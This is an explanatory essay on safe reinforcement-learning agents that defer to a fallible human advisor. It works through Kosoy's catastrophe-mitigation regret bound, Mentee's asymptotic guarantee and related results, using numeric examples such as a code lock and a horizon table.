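Requiring advisors to agree would be safer. If two people each slip once in 10,000 steps, independently, they make the same slip on the same step at most once in 100 million. But requiring agreement doesn't help when neither advisor knows of a danger. Two cleaners who have never heard of the toxic gas could both approve the mixture. The requirement also gives the agent even less chance to learn about a good action that only one advisor ever takes.

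### What a guarantee in the limit is worth

Mentee is guaranteed to *eventually* do at least as well as its advisor would from the same position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this guarantee modest. They defend it by arguing that familiar goals such as asymptotic optimality are unsuitable in dangerous worlds, so researchers need to find out which formal results are possible instead. Without knowing this, they write, there is a sense in which "even empirical work will be deeply aimless."

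Plaut and colleagues group this guarantee, and the similar one for the pessimistic agent, with other measures that do not penalize earlier errors. They consider such measures a poor fit for high-stakes uses.

Their own result and Kosoy's both bound the agent's total loss over a chosen horizon, so a fall down the stairs on the first day counts in full. These results also involve a limit, but it describes how the bound improves from one agent to the next as the designer chooses longer horizons. Such a bound is much more useful to anyone deciding whether to switch an agent on, even if the hidden constants make the actual numbers hard to know.

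A fallible advisor weakens both kinds of guarantee. Mentee's guarantee still holds after a disaster shared by the agent and the advisor, but is then worthless. With a fixed-horizon guarantee, the designer can make the agent more careful over longer horizons but can't do the same for the advisor. For example, a person who slips once in 10,000 steps will still slip that often if the designer sets the discount factor closer to 1.

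### An advisor who cannot prevent the disaster

Kosoy's original conditions also exclude an advisor who starts out in danger. Suppose a building has a gas leak and a small chance of exploding on every step. Any delay loses some long-run value on average, so a sane advisor would have to take the best way out at once. But an advisor who could do that would hardly need the agent. Kosoy's own example is the risk that an unfriendly AI causes a catastrophe, which people may not be able to prevent by themselves.

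*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, and safe ones, where it has been dealt with. The agent must get from a dangerous state to a safe one without passing through a corrupt state, and then stay safe. The mitigation time, $\bar\tau$, is the expected number of steps the best policy needs to reach safety.

In dangerous states, she allows the world to produce a disaster whatever anyone does, and the advisor to take any action, each with probability $\delta$ per step. Otherwise, the advisor must avoid actions that destroy long-run value and must take the best step towards safety with probability above $\epsilon$. In safe states, the advisor may never take an action that destroys long-run value.

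The post gives a simple form of the regret bound for cases in which disasters come much sooner than the agent's horizon and the mitigation time is much shorter than the horizon. With $\alpha=1-\gamma$, so that the horizon is $1/\alpha$ steps, the normalized regret is

$$O\big(\delta\,\bar\tau^{1/4}\,\alpha^{-3/4}\big).$$

This comes roughly from counting the steps the agent could spend in danger. Without the disasters, an agent of the earlier kind would lose a fraction of order $(\bar\tau\alpha)^{1/4}$ of its reward, which is equivalent to losing about $\bar\tau^{1/4}\alpha^{-3/4}$ steps over a horizon of $1/\alpha$ steps. In the worst case, the agent spends all of those lost steps in danger, and each one adds a risk of $\delta$.

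This regret compares the agent with the best possible policy, so the agent can't achieve low regret by failing along with its advisor. In some cases, the agent can be almost certain to succeed where the advisor alone would almost certainly fail.

Kosoy's example is like a lock that takes a code of $n$ binary digits. On each step, the agent can add a digit or erase the last one, and each of these steps causes a disaster with probability $\delta$. Submitting the right code brings permanent safety, and submitting a wrong one brings ruin. The advisor adds and erases digits at random. If a complete code is right, the advisor submits it with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise erases a digit. If the code is wrong, the advisor submits it only with probability $\delta$.

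Kosoy lets $\delta$ shrink like $n^{-5}$ and the horizon grow like $n^6$. With $n = 30$ digits and all constants set to 1, the chance of a disaster is about one in 24 million per step, and the horizon is 729 million steps. The advisor would need on the order of a billion steps to find the code by chance. We would expect about 44 disasters in that time, so the advisor has almost no chance of finding the code first.

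An agent with two candidate codes on its list could write out one of them and delegate. With $\epsilon=0.1$, if the advisor refuses 28 times to submit that code, the code has only about a 5% chance of being right. The agent then writes out the other code and delegates again. The whole process takes about 160 steps, with a risk of disaster below 1 in 100,000. The general bound is far more pessimistic and, with its constant set to 1, allows the agent to lose 43% of the reward.

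Kosoy notes that one can read this example as a version of AI researcher Paul Christiano's "approval-directed" agent. In this reading, each string of digits is a plan that the advisor may approve or reject.

The agent succeeds here because it has a short list of candidate codes. The advisor can tell whether a code is right but can't find the right one in time. With 30 digits there are about a billion possible codes, far too many for the agent to try if all of them were on its list. Kosoy keeps the number of hypotheses and $\epsilon$ fixed and doesn't work out how they affect the bound. She points out that for an infinite list of worlds, the bound would also depend on the probability the agent initially gave the true one.

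Her bound also requires disasters to become rarer as the horizon grows. The next table keeps $\delta$ at one in 10 billion and the mitigation time at ten steps, again with the hidden constant set to 1.

| Horizon in steps | Disasters expected if the agent stays in danger throughout | Share of reward the bound allows the agent to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 | 3% |
| 1 trillion | 100 | 18% |
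| 10 trillion | 1,000 | 100% |
| 100 trillion | 10,000 | 100% (no guarantee) |

The theorem can guarantee a lot even when the danger is serious. At a horizon of a trillion steps, an agent that stayed in danger would almost certainly be ruined, while the bound limits the loss to 18%. But from 10 trillion steps on, the theorem guarantees nothing. A longer horizon improved the bound with the original sane advisor, but it makes the bound worse when the rate of disasters is fixed.

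The theorem allows for slips by the advisor because the agent is supposed to leave dangerous states soon. If an action ruins everything once in 1,000 uses, taking it ten times on the way to safety adds a risk of only about 1%. If the agent then keeps taking it for another 1,000 steps, the risk rises to about 63%. So the advisor still has to be perfectly sane in safe states.

Kosoy considers this requirement fairly realistic. She says the agent only needs some way to rearrange the world that the advisor would endorse, that doesn't destroy much value, and that leaves no impending catastrophe that only the agent could prevent. The agent might even create other agents and then shut itself down. Its actions would then have no effect, so no advice about them could do harm.

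That would satisfy the formal condition, but the new agents would still face any remaining dangers. If the original agent keeps running, its advisor must never again take an action with even a one-in-1,000 chance of ruin when a safer one would do as well. The advisor from the first example, who slips once in 10,000 steps, doesn't meet this condition.
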